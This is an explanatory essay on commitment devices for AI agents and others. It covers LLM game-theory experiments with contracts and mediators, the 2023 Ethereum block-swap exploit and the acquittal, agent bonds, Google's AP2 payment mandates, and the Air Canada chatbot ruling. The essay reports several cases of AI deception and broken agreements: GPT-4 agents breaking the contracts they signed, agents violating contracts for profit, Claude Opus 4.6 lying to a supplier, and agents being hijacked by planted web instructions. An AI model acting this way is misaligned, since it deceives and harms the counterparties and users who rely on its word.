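Each model can choose its own action or delegate the choice to a **mediator** that follows a published rule. A good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If Alice delegates, Bob gets 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If she doesn't, delegating and defecting give Bob the same result, so he never does worse by delegating. A rule that cooperated for a lone delegator would be bad, because Bob could get 3 by defecting when Alice delegates.

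A **contract** sets a payment for each action and takes effect only if everyone signs. In the earlier example, a player who cooperated received 2 from the other player.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes was used in the game.

### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers all four mechanisms. Suppose a game has an equilibrium, but another combination of actions would leave every player better off, as mutual cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma. With any one of the mechanisms in place, the players can get those better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repeated play and reputation, this requires that another round be likely enough, and reputation also requires the longer records.

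In the proof, all players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and they return to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. For contracts, the proof uses a payment larger than anything a player could gain by departing. Each player who does its part collects that payment from each of the others, so the payments cancel if all players do their part.

The theorem assumes that players care only about their points and can see everything that has happened so far, and that mediators and contracts work exactly as specified. The models in the experiment saw only three past rounds. For such shortened records, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, which allows threats of punishment that a player would not want to carry out.

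The theorem also doesn't imply that players will cooperate. Refusing every contract and always defecting is still an equilibrium, so researchers have to test whether models reach the better one.

### What the models did

The table shows the average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
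|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| repeated play | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| reputation, partner's moves only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| reputation, longer records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these percentages are also the share of cooperative moves, because each cooperative move adds the same amount to the total. In the trust game, they measure only how often the investor invested, because the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whether the trustee shares or keeps everything.

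Contracts did best overall and mediators came second. Contracts had their largest lead in the public goods game, where each player faces two others. They did slightly worse than repeated play in the trust game, probably because good contracts for it are harder to write. Most models' proposals for that game made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude's. Mediators did less well because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available.

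The models mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoffs, as one would expect if the mechanisms worked by changing incentives. However, their stated reasons may not be their real ones.

A contract could also hurt a model that signed it. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's figure is very uncertain (±0.62), but the payments evidently transferred a good deal between players. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

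### Changing partners

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 77% with a fixed partner to 41% when partners changed every round. In the traveler's dilemma, the models did slightly worse with reputation than with no mechanism. The longer records, which the theorem requires, made results worse in every game.

The models didn't seem to use the records as expected in theory. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before any player had a reputation, all but the two Gemini models free-rode or undercut at least half the time.

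Further tests in the prisoner's dilemma support the same conclusion. When the researchers raised the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9, cooperation in the simpler version of reputation fell from 54% to 32%, even though a player should care more about its reputation when more rounds are likely. With a fixed partner, the chance of another round made little difference. So the models may cooperate with a fixed partner because they recognize a familiar kind of game, not because they weigh future losses against present gains.

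### Selection among the models

If people can choose their agents, they will tend to drop models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard method from evolutionary game theory. They started with equal numbers of each model and used the payoffs they had already measured to repeatedly increase the share of models that earned more than average.

Without a mechanism, the average fell from 7% to 2%, because the models that sometimes cooperated lost out to those that didn't. It rose from 59% to 99% with repeated play, and reached almost 100% with mediators and contracts. The method could not be applied to reputation, where a model's results depend on a whole group that changes.

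This is good evidence that agents do better by cooperating under these mechanisms, at least against these opponents. But the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models, so it could not produce a new agent built to find loopholes in a contract. Tewolde and colleagues list purpose-built agents as future work.

### Who carried out the contracts

Once the models had signed a contract, the researchers' software applied it to their scores, so no model ever had to decide whether to keep it. A model that delegated its move to the mediator couldn't take it back either, because the software played the mediator's action. The study therefore measures what enforcement does once it exists, but not how two agents would obtain it.

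Suppose the contract that pays 2 points to a player who cooperates delivers each payment only with probability *p*. Cooperating costs Alice 1 point and brings her 2*p* on average, so she cooperates only if *p* is above one half. In the experiment, *p* was 1. If nobody collects the payments, *p* is zero and the signed contract leaves the original game unchanged.

Enforcement was also free. Ostrom's groups had to pay to fine one another, and when they did so without discussion, the fines cost them as much as they gained. If two companies' agents signed a contract, someone would have to find out who had cooperated and make the other side pay. That cost could reduce contracts' lead over repeated play, which needs no one to collect payments.

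Repeated play and reputation still relied on the software to keep accurate records. The software also gave each agent a fixed ID number, so an agent that cheated could not return under a new identity.

None of the models in this study could make a bare promise, because Tewolde and colleagues leave out cheap talk on theoretical grounds.

### Contracts among learning agents

Researchers were adding contracts to such games before language-model agents existed. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) worked with programs that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Their contract makes a defector give the other player 1.5 points. A lone defector then gets −1.5, and cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever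 the other player does.

In Cleanup, one of the games, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract lets one agent pay another for each piece of waste it removes.

Christoffersen and colleagues go further than Theorem 1 by proving that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, *every* subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. The proof requires that the agents can observe everything and that only one of them can propose a contract. The guarantee fails if two can. The proposer keeps the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused.

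For comparison, some agents could give each other reward but couldn't commit to it in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, they did as badly as agents that couldn't give at all, while agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward in groups of two, four and eight. In harder games, agents with contracts struggled to learn how valuable a contract was, and did better after practicing under randomly chosen contracts.

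In the paper, a contract changes the agent's reward directly, so "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract." An agent can still defect, but it can't keep the money if it does.

### Agents that signed and then paid the penalty

*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023) was an early attempt to study such games with language models. Flashbots, an Ethereum research and development company, then sponsored a project that gave language models the kind of contract Christoffersen and colleagues had used. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One agent could propose a penalty, the others voted on it, and code transferred the money at the end of each round.

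GPT-4 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma soon learned to cooperate. The paper reports that total rewards tripled, but that doesn't fit the payoffs in its sample prompt. There, mutual cooperation gives each agent 20 and mutual defection gives each 10. In the public goods game, agents contributed everything in 80% of runs. In one of the other runs, an agent refused a contract and contributed nothing, and the rest gradually copied it.

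In Harvest, a harder game, four agents pick apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so picking the last few in an area hurts everyone. Contracts that penalized this raised total rewards by 33%, and the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. But there were only five runs of each version.

Several times, GPT-4 agents proposed or accepted a contract against picking apples in sparse areas, then picked them anyway and paid the penalty. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 agents rarely had this problem because they more often refused to sign. Flashbots' *FRP-38*, the company's summary of the project, takes this as a sign that GPT-4 is "pro-social". It could equally be a planning failure, in which the agent agreed to a rule that sounded fair, then lost track of the rule when it saw an apple. The sample transcripts make that plausible. In one, GPT-4 proposes a sensible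 penalty but misreads the payoff table and concludes that it should cooperate even if the other side rejects the contract.

A penalty only deters an agent that takes it into account. In Schelling's example, the buyer makes his bet because he knows it will change what he does later. The GPT-4 agents sometimes broke their agreements despite real penalties for doing so, but they still earned more on average in games with contracts than without. Yan and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had more freedom to design contracts.

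### Contracts that agents negotiate and perform themselves

Two studies from the summer of 2026 come closer to ordinary contracting. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents cross a board of colored squares. To enter a square, an agent must give up a chip of that color, and each agent starts with chips mostly of one color. An agent gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it never arrives.

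In one version, the agents agree to supply chips for some of each other's moves, but either can still refuse when a chip is due. On some boards, each agent needs exactly two chips from the other. An agent that has already received its two chips can save 10 points by refusing to hand over the two it promised, which may leave its partner with zero points instead of 70.

The researchers then add contracts. In one kind, a program hands over the promised chip automatically, and an agent scores zero if it has run out of chips to give. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language, so the agents don't have to write it as code. Before each move, a separate language model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers that move. If it does, the software transfers the chip. The agents therefore depend on that model's reading of their agreement.

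Wyse and colleagues report that contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the results don't show how well two different models would understand each other's terms.

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, studied how agents negotiate and carry out agreements. When future conditions were only slightly uncertain, the agents agreed on efficient contracts. With more uncertainty, they often negotiated contracts that were impossible to satisfy or that didn't benefit both sides, and they did worse than simple rules of thumb. They also frequently violated their contracts for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to meet.

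## The signed Ethereum block of April 2023

In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made $20 million to $25 million on the Ethereum blockchain by running a program that signed for one block of transactions and then published another. They lost about 1 ether of their deposit, worth about $1,800 at the time. US prosecutors charged them with fraud in 2024, and a federal judge acquitted them in November 2026. Unlike the language models in the contract experiments, which played for points, the brothers had real money at stake and had signed with a key that anyone could check, but they still did better by breaking the rule.

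### Why a proposer signs a block it hasn't seen

Ethereum is a public record of payments and programs. Thousands of computers keep identical copies of it by adding the same blocks in the same order. The network divides time into 12-second slots and allows one new block in each. Anyone who deposits 32 ether can run a validator, a program with its own signing key. The network picks one validator at random to propose the block for each slot, and other validators vote for the block they have received.

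The sequence of transactions within a block can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a large order to buy a token is waiting in the public queue. A trading bot can buy the token just before that order, let the order push up the price, and sell straight afterwards. Traders call this a sandwich, and it makes the person who placed the large order pay more. Specialist firms called builders collect such trades, assemble whole blocks from them, and bid for the right to have their block published.

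A builder and a proposer who don't know each other can't easily make this sale. If the builder shows its block first, the proposer can copy the profitable trades into its own block and pay nothing. If the proposer accepts a block unseen, the block may be invalid or the payment may be missing. MEV-Boost, software that Flashbots developed and most validators use, puts a third party called a relay between the two.

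*Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake*, an analysis by the crypto investment firm Paradigm, describes the steps. The relay checks the builder's block and the payment. It then sends the proposer the payment amount and the block's header, a short summary that uses a hash to fix the block's contents without showing them. The proposer signs the header offering the highest payment and sends it back. The relay publishes the full block and shows it to the proposer only after receiving the signed header.

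The hash prevents anyone from swapping the contents later, and the signature is evidence that the proposer accepted them. But the proposer still has its key and can sign a different header for the same slot a second later. Flashbots' *Post mortem* of the incident describes proposers as committing to a block when they sign its header. That is a commitment in Schelling's sense only if signing a second header would leave them worse off.

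### The rule against signing two blocks

Ethereum takes part of the deposit of any validator that signs two different blocks for one slot, and expels the validator. This penalty, called slashing, is meant to discourage a kind of fraud that has nothing to do with trading bots. Suppose a proposer sends one block to half the network and a different block to the rest. In the first, Alice pays Bob's shop, and in the second she sends the same money to another account of her own. Bob sees the first block and hands over the goods, then finds that the network has settled on the second.

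The two signed headers are enough to prove the breach. A program can use the validator's public key to confirm that both signatures are genuine, then check that the headers are for the same slot and differ from each other. The check doesn't depend on which header came first, what the validator's owner intended, or anyone's testimony. Ethereum's software can therefore impose the penalty without a judge.

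Most broken promises leave no such proof. If the trustee in the trust game signs "I will share" and keeps the $20, the investor has only the signed promise. She needs a bank record to show that the payment didn't arrive, and the trustee may reply that the money is on its way or that she gave the wrong account number. Signatures alone can prove a breach only if committing it requires the promiser to sign something that conflicts with an earlier signed statement.

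Some commercial promises can take this form. An agent that sells concert tickets could promise to sell each seat only once and sign every sale with the seat number. Two buyers with signed tickets for the same seat would then have complete proof that the agent broke its promise, if they found each other.

A broken promise of exclusive supply is harder to prove. Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier in the vending simulation that it was ordering "exclusively from you". A signed order to a competitor would have exposed the lie, but only if the supplier had obtained it, and the agent could have signed that order with a different key. A block proposer can't avoid detection by using a second key, because the network accepts a block for a given slot only from the validator it has picked.

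Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that one key signed twice. An operator who runs a backup machine with the same key can lose part of the deposit because both machines signed, and the software treats that accident the same as a theft.

### How the brothers' block replaced the builder's

The brothers set up more than a dozen validators, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*, and the network eventually picked one to propose a block. Late on April 2, the brothers placed orders in the public queue to attract sandwich bots. Several bots responded, and a builder included their trades in a block offered through a relay named ultra sound.

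The brothers' validator sent back a signed header that could not belong to any valid block. The relay confirmed the signature but didn't check the header. It tried to publish the block, the network rejected it, and the relay gave the validator the block's contents anyway. The brothers then built and published their own block. According to BTC-Echo, a German news site, they kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own buy orders with large sales. The bots had pushed up the price of the tokens, and the brothers sold at that price, leaving the bots with almost worthless tokens.

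Flashbots put the gain at about $20 million, and prosecutors at about $25 million. BTC-Echo reports that the network expelled the validator and fined it about 1 ether for signing two blocks in one slot. The invalid header could not serve as a block, but the signature on it still counted as one of the two conflicting signatures.

According to Flashbots, the signature was correct but the header was invalid, although some news reports say that the relay accepted an invalid signature. The relay released the block's contents even though the signature couldn't show whether a block with that header could go onto the blockchain.

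### The missing check and the small penalty

The relay's mistake made the theft much easier. A proposer that signs a valid header and then publishes a different block normally has to race the relay, which has a head start in sending the original block to the other validators. Because this header was invalid, the relay had no valid block to send, and the proposer did not have to race it.

The penalty was also too small. As in the trust game, a deposit deters a breach only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. The brothers were practically certain to lose 1 ether, since they published one of the two signatures themselves and the relay had the other. But 1 ether was worth about $1,800, roughly 0.009% of the $20 million they gained. Even the whole deposit of 32 ether, about $58,000, would have been less than 0.3% of the gain.

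A penalty of this size is still too small once the relay's mistake is corrected. Suppose the proposer now has to win the race and loses $1,800 whether it wins or not. Ignoring the cost of setting the trap and the payment it gives up for the original block, the proposer profits on average from trying if its chance of winning is better than about one in 11,000. If the network took the full 32 ether, a chance of one in 350 would still be enough.

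A large enough penalty would have deterred the brothers even with the faulty relay, but it would have had to exceed 11,000 ether. If every validator had to deposit that much, the roughly 120 million ether in existence would be enough for fewer than 11,000 validators, and Ethereum had more than half a million at the time.

The penalty was small because Ethereum's designers were mainly worried about large groups of validators attacking the shared record. A validator loses little if it breaks the rule alone, but it can lose its entire deposit if many others break it at around the same time. This makes rewriting the record very expensive, but the penalty doesn't depend on how much money a proposer could take from one block. The network also destroys the ether it takes through slashing, so none of it went to the owners of the bots.

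### What the patches changed

Flashbots released a patch within hours of learning about the theft. Relays stopped giving a proposer the contents of a block until they had published it. They also had to change the software that passes blocks to the rest of the network, because it sent blocks out before checking them.

While investigating, the relay teams found a related way to cheat. A proposer could return its signed header too late for the block to make its slot and still receive the block's contents. If it also had the next slot, it could use those contents in its own block. It would sign nothing that conflicts with its first signature, so it would leave no proof of a breach. Flashbots notes that a dishonest proposer who is late looks exactly like an honest one who is late because of distance from the relay or waiting for a better bid.

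The relays responded by refusing to hand over any block more than two seconds into the slot. Honest validators then began to miss their slots, and the relays extended the limit to three seconds. Like the third party who sometimes penalizes a trustee that shared, the relays sometimes penalized honest proposers, because they couldn't distinguish honest lateness from malicious lateness. A stricter limit therefore meant more losses for honest proposers.

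Paradigm describes five safeguards, including a check for a second signed block before publication and a random delay of up to half a second, all of which slowed the relays down. Validators vote four seconds into a slot, so a block that arrives later gets few votes, and the next proposer may replace it. In the worst hour of the following days, the network discarded 13 blocks that it had first accepted, or 4.3% of the total, about five times the usual rate. Developers then reversed many of the changes but kept the two that Paradigm considers most useful: checking that the block is valid and looking for a conflicting block before publishing.

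A proposer could no longer use an invalid header to get the contents, but it could still sign a valid header, learn the contents and try to get the network to accept a second block instead. Flashbots warned that a proposer could improve its chances by running many of its own computers on the network, to receive the relay's block early or even cut the relay off from everyone else. Paradigm suggested reconsidering the penalty but added that losing all 32 ether might not deter a proposer when the prize is very large.

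Ethereum's Pectra upgrade in May 2025 cut the immediate penalty from 1/32 of a validator's deposit to 1/4096, which is less than 0.01 ether on a deposit of 32. The upgrade also let operators combine many validators into one with a much larger deposit, and the old fraction would have made a single accident very expensive for them. Validators that break the rule in large numbers still face a much heavier penalty. Ethereum therefore relies even less than before on the immediate penalty to stop a lone proposer from stealing the contents of a block.

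The main protection comes from the relays' checks and from keeping trades private. BTC-Echo wrote after the acquittal that relays had tightened their checks and that traders could send orders directly to builders through private services. It doesn't consider the underlying problem solved, because orders in the public queue still attract bots and the private services concentrate the risk in a few companies. Paradigm discussed moving the exchange between builders and proposers into Ethereum's own rules, but warned that one version would still be vulnerable to a proposer who signs two blocks.

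### The honest validator theory

A federal grand jury in New York indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud and for conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering. According to the official description of the charges, quoted in Lee (2026), they exploited "the very integrity of the Ethereum blockchain". Wire fraud is the US federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. It usually requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person who receives it. A promise can be such a statement if the person making it never intends to keep it, so it mattered a great deal whether the validator's signature was a promise.

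Prosecutors said the brothers used "false pretenses by holding themselves out as an honest validator", as quoted in Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*. The relay keeps a block secret until the proposer has signed for it, and traders send valuable orders through builders because they expect this to protect them. The brothers took part in the exchange like any other validator and used its reliance on signatures to obtain trades they intended to tamper with. In the prosecutors' view, their conduct implied a false statement, much as handing over a check implies that the bank will honor it.

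The defense called the idea that the brothers had posed as an honest validator nonsensical, and asked when they were supposed to have done so. The brothers had never told the bots' owners anything about themselves, and the software was public. One of their lawyers, Katherine Trefz, said in her opening statement that the trading strategy fitted "this very competitive trading environment", according to Raymond's Reuters report *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*.

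Two advocacy groups supported the brothers. Coin Center (2025) filed a brief against the honest validator theory, which it thought would impose a new code of conduct on everyone who runs a validator. The DeFi Education Fund (2025) argued that prosecutors hadn't identified any existing law or rule for developers that the brothers had broken and were using the fraud statute to create one retroactively.

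Engineers' use of the word "honest" gives the defense some support. Paradigm calls it "honest" to publish a block promptly and "rational" to delay it to earn more. A validator that publishes late for profit isn't honest in this technical sense, but few people would accuse its owner of fraud. But a relay hands over a block only in return for a signature, and the brothers knew that the relay would misinterpret theirs. The prosecution's theory therefore rested on a real exchange, although the brothers had not stated their intentions.

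After a trial of nearly four weeks, the jury couldn't agree on a verdict. On November 7, 2025, jurors told Judge Jessica Clarke that some of them had cried and many hadn't slept, and she declared a mistrial.

### Was the penalty a rule or a price?

The brothers then asked Clarke to acquit them, arguing that no reasonable jury could have convicted them on the government's evidence. According to DL News, she asked at the hearing whether the slashing penalty operated "like a rule". James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, said it was merely a "disincentive" and pointed out that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service.

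Prosecutor Danielle Kudla replied that the absence of such terms didn't matter, since nearly every step the brothers took was meant to trick the bots. According to MEV-Boost's specifications, its design was meant to prevent validators from modifying blocks. Flashbots had also hurried to fix the fault, and the bots' owners had testified that they wouldn't have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen.

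Clarke acquitted the brothers on November 16, 2026, concluding that the government had failed to prove a material misrepresentation. *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), an article by the law firm Steptoe, gives the fullest account of her reasoning. The orders that the brothers used as bait came with no promise of a place in a particular block, and the network carried them out less than a minute later. The government also hadn't shown that the signature was a promise to publish a valid block. It could equally have been a commitment either to propose the block or to pay the penalty.

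On that second reading, the validator could either keep its promise or pay a penalty, and it paid the penalty. Likewise, nobody would call Schelling's house buyer a fraud for paying more than $16,000 and forfeiting his bet. If only a penalty backs an agreement, and the penalty is too small to deter a breach, the other side has no further obligation to appeal to.

Clarke also considered the false entries in the header. The relay hadn't checked them, so they didn't influence what it did, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*. The missing check let the brothers see the block's contents in 2023, and in 2026 it meant that the false entries hadn't deceived anyone in the legal sense. The relay did rely on the signature, but on Clarke's reading the government hadn't proved that the signature was a false statement.

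She compared the case with spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel to give a false impression of supply or demand. Spoofing can be fraud on a regulated market because the market's rules forbid it and other traders rely on those rules. Protos quoted her as describing Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She relied partly on a 2025 ruling in which another judge in the same court set aside Avraham Eisenberg's conviction for wire fraud. Eisenberg had withdrawn more than $100 million from the trading platform Mango Markets after manipulating prices there. Prosecutors have appealed that ruling.

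The acquittal doesn't establish that anyone may take whatever a faulty program releases. Clarke wrote that she wasn't deciding whether the brothers' conduct was moral or whether it had violated laws they weren't charged under. A civil court would also require less proof than a criminal one. Steptoe suggests that clearer rules or binding terms might have brought the case closer to ordinary spoofing. If validators had agreed in writing to publish only the block they signed for, the signature would have been much easier to present as a promise.

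### Sizing a bond for an AI agent

The same problems arise in proposals to back AI agents with a deposit, sometimes called bonded recourse. An agent's operator puts up money before the agent deals with anyone, and people the agent harms can claim against that money. The deposit gives the operator a reason to choose a reliable model and limit what the model can do. It may have less effect on the model's own choices, since some of the GPT-4 agents in the Flashbots project agreed to penalties and then broke the rule anyway.

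A bond has two purposes, which can require very different amounts. It has to outweigh the operator's gain to deter a breach, and it has to cover the victims' losses to compensate them. An operator might save $1,000 by storing customers' passport details carelessly, and the customers might lose $1 million if someone steals those details. A bond of a few thousand dollars could be enough to make the operator careful, but it would cover very little of the customers' losses if the theft happened anyway.

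An agent can also make many promises against the same bond. Suppose a travel agent run by software takes 100 bookings a day, and customers pay $200 each about 30 days before they travel. At any time it holds $600,000 for 3,000 trips that haven't happened yet. A $10,000 bond is far more than the price of one booking, but the operator could close the business, lose the bond and keep the $600,000. Ethereum's deposit has a similar weakness because it stays the same whether a block contains $20 or $20 million of vulnerable trades.

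Locking up the full $600,000 is possible but expensive. If the operator could otherwise earn 8% a year on that money, the bond costs it $48,000 a year, or about $1.30 for each of its 36,500 bookings. If customers could prove only half of all breaches, the bond would have to be twice as large to deter breaches, and would cost about $2.60 per booking. A business that makes $4 on each booking would lose a third of its profit in the first case and two-thirds in the second. An honest operator also pays this cost until the claims period ends.

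An insurer could put up the bond for a fee, so the operator would need less capital. But the insurer would then bear the loss when the agent breaks a promise. The operator is deterred only if the insurer can recover the money from it or refuse to cover it again, and a new company with few assets may not care about either.

Limiting what the agent can take is often cheaper than raising the bond. After the theft on Ethereum, Flashbots urged traders to consider how much money their strategies put at risk. A bot that can spend only $50,000 can't lose $5 million. The travel company could have a bank hold each customer's money until the trip begins. The company would then have much less to gain by disappearing, and the bond would only need to cover smaller failures, such as a hotel room that doesn't match its description.

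No bond covers every harm. If the losses are larger than the bond, the victims have to find the operator and sue for the rest, as a passenger did successfully when Air Canada's chatbot gave him wrong information. If the operator is a company that owns nothing except the bond, they can recover nothing more. A bond also stops deterring the operator once it is certain to be used up. After claims against the travel company exceed $600,000, another broken promise costs the operator nothing, so the arrangement needs a rule that suspends the agent well before that point.

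Someone also has to decide which claims are valid. Software can pay out when an agent has signed two sales of the same seat, but it can't check whether a hotel was as quiet as the agent promised. The operator and customer could name an arbitrator, or let another language model read the messages and decide, but either can be wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of valid claims and 20% of false ones. If every customer with a good hotel room also made a claim for $200, the operator would lose an average of $40 a booking, ten times its profit. Charging people who lose their claims would discourage this, but it would discourage some customers with small, genuine complaints too.

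The terms of the bond should also specify whether paying it ends the operator's obligation. If it does, the operator can choose between providing the trip and giving up the money, much as Clarke thought the validator might have been free to do. If the operator still owes the trip, a customer whose loss is greater than the payout has a claim for the rest.

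## Signed payment mandates and the Air Canada chatbot

When an agent breaks a promise that no bond covers, the other party has to recover its money through a bank or a court. Signatures can help, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates a signed record of each purchase an AI agent makes, but a buyer whose order never arrives still has to seek a refund elsewhere. In British Columbia, a passenger won money from Air Canada over something its chatbot had written, using a screenshot as proof.

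### What each signature proves

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that creates open standards, in April 2026. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the donation as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. A FIDO working group will develop AP2 further alongside a similar framework from Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

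Card payment systems are normally designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes instead that an AI agent is shopping and that nobody can reliably stop a malicious web page from hijacking it with planted instructions. It therefore classes every language model as a potential attacker. Buyers approve purchases on a screen that runs ordinary code, and merchants and payment companies also have to use ordinary code to check those approvals.

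In AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the buyer authorizes the agent through signed documents called mandates. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate covering what the agent may buy, and the payment companies receive a Payment Mandate covering how and how much it may pay. If the buyer is present, they approve the final purchase directly. If they want the agent to shop alone, they approve *open* mandates that set limits, and the agent later uses its own key to sign *closed* mandates for a specific purchase.

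| Signed document | Who signs it | What it can show in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | merchant | the goods, price and terms it offered |
| Open mandates | buyer, or the agent's provider for the buyer | the limits the buyer approved, and which agent could act within them |
| Closed mandates | agent, or the buyer's side if the buyer is present | the exact purchase and payment authorized |
| Checkout receipt | merchant | whether it accepted the order |
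| Payment receipt | merchant's payment processor | whether the payment succeeded |

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart, so anyone who holds all the documents can check that they refer to the same order. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes mandates as evidence of consent that someone may need to verify months later. To protect privacy, the merchant and the payment companies normally see only the documents they need. In a dispute, someone has to collect all the documents, and the specification doesn't yet provide an automated way to fetch the merchant's documents.

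The "buyer's" signature may also come from the company that provides the agent. That company shows the buyer the terms, gets the buyer's consent, and signs with its own key. If the buyer later denies agreeing, the signature proves only that the company's key was used, and the merchant must rely on the company's account of what the buyer saw.

### A $199 purchase that goes wrong

AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase of limited-edition gold sneakers for $199. The buyer, here called Alice, has approved one pair in a women's size 9, from one named merchant, for no more than $200. Her open mandates expire after an hour.

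Suppose someone hijacks her agent and it tries to pay the merchant $250. The digital wallet that holds her card has to compare the amount with her limit before releasing any payment details, so it refuses. This part of AP2 is a strategic commitment in Schelling's sense, because the wallet's check removes the agent's option to overspend.

The protection is weaker if the hijacked agent buys the same shoes twice, because each purchase is within the $200 limit. The rules forbid the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has proof that the first attempt failed, but wallets and payment companies are allowed but not required to refuse the second purchase. Two closed mandates signed under the same single-use open mandate would be good evidence of the breach, much like the two signed blocks on Ethereum. However, AP2 has no deposit to confiscate, as Ethereum does, so someone still has to decide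 who pays for the second pair.

Now suppose the agent behaves perfectly and the merchant never sends the shoes. By signing the cart, the merchant signaled that it would fulfill the order. Alice can prove that the merchant offered the shoes at $199 with standard shipping and accepted her order, and that the payment succeeded. But the receipts have no field for delivery. If the merchant replies that the parcel arrived, Alice's bank will have to check the carrier's records, which are outside AP2.

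Alice would normally ask her bank to reverse the payment under the card network's rules. AP2's specification does not cover how disputes are resolved and aims only to supply evidence for resolving them. That evidence can still affect what the merchant does. If the shoes cost the merchant $120, it earns $79 by sending them. If it sends nothing, it earns $199, or zero if the bank reverses the payment. It therefore does better to send them if it thinks the chance of a reversal is above about 60%. The bank's power to reverse the payment gives the merchant a reason to send the shoes, and signed documents can strengthen that reason by making the order hard to deny.

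Developers can also combine AP2 with x402, a protocol that lets agents pay in stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of a currency). Alice would have the same kind of evidence of her order, but no card network could reverse the payment. She would have to either persuade the merchant to refund her or take it to court.

The signatures can also count against Alice. PayPal tells developers that mandates give merchants "dispute-grade evidence". Suppose she asked for size 8, the agent wrote size 9 into the mandate, and she approved it without noticing. The merchant can then prove that it sent exactly what she authorized. Her best hope is the 30-day return policy in the cart, which is another promise from the merchant.

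Her agent could also break a promise that isn't in a mandate. If it promised to find the best price and then paid $199 for shoes that another shop sold for $120, every check would pass. The mandates would show that she had agreed to pay up to $200 and had named this merchant. She would need a copy of the conversation to show what the agent had told her.

### A refund that a chatbot got wrong

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are lower fares for people traveling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out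 applications after travel.

Moffatt bought full-fare tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the lower fare six days after the conversation, and spent weeks emailing the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada says it offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture. It didn't refund the difference in fares, and Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which handles small claims.

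The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

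On February 14, 2024, he ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. (The two full fares listed in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so the damages appear to be $10 too low.)

Because the claim was about a careless statement, Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract or intended anything. This kind of claim is useful against companies that use AI agents, because an agent's intentions are hard to establish. But it doesn't cover every broken promise. If the chatbot had described the policy correctly and the airline had then refused to follow it, Moffatt would have needed a different claim, most naturally for breach of contract.

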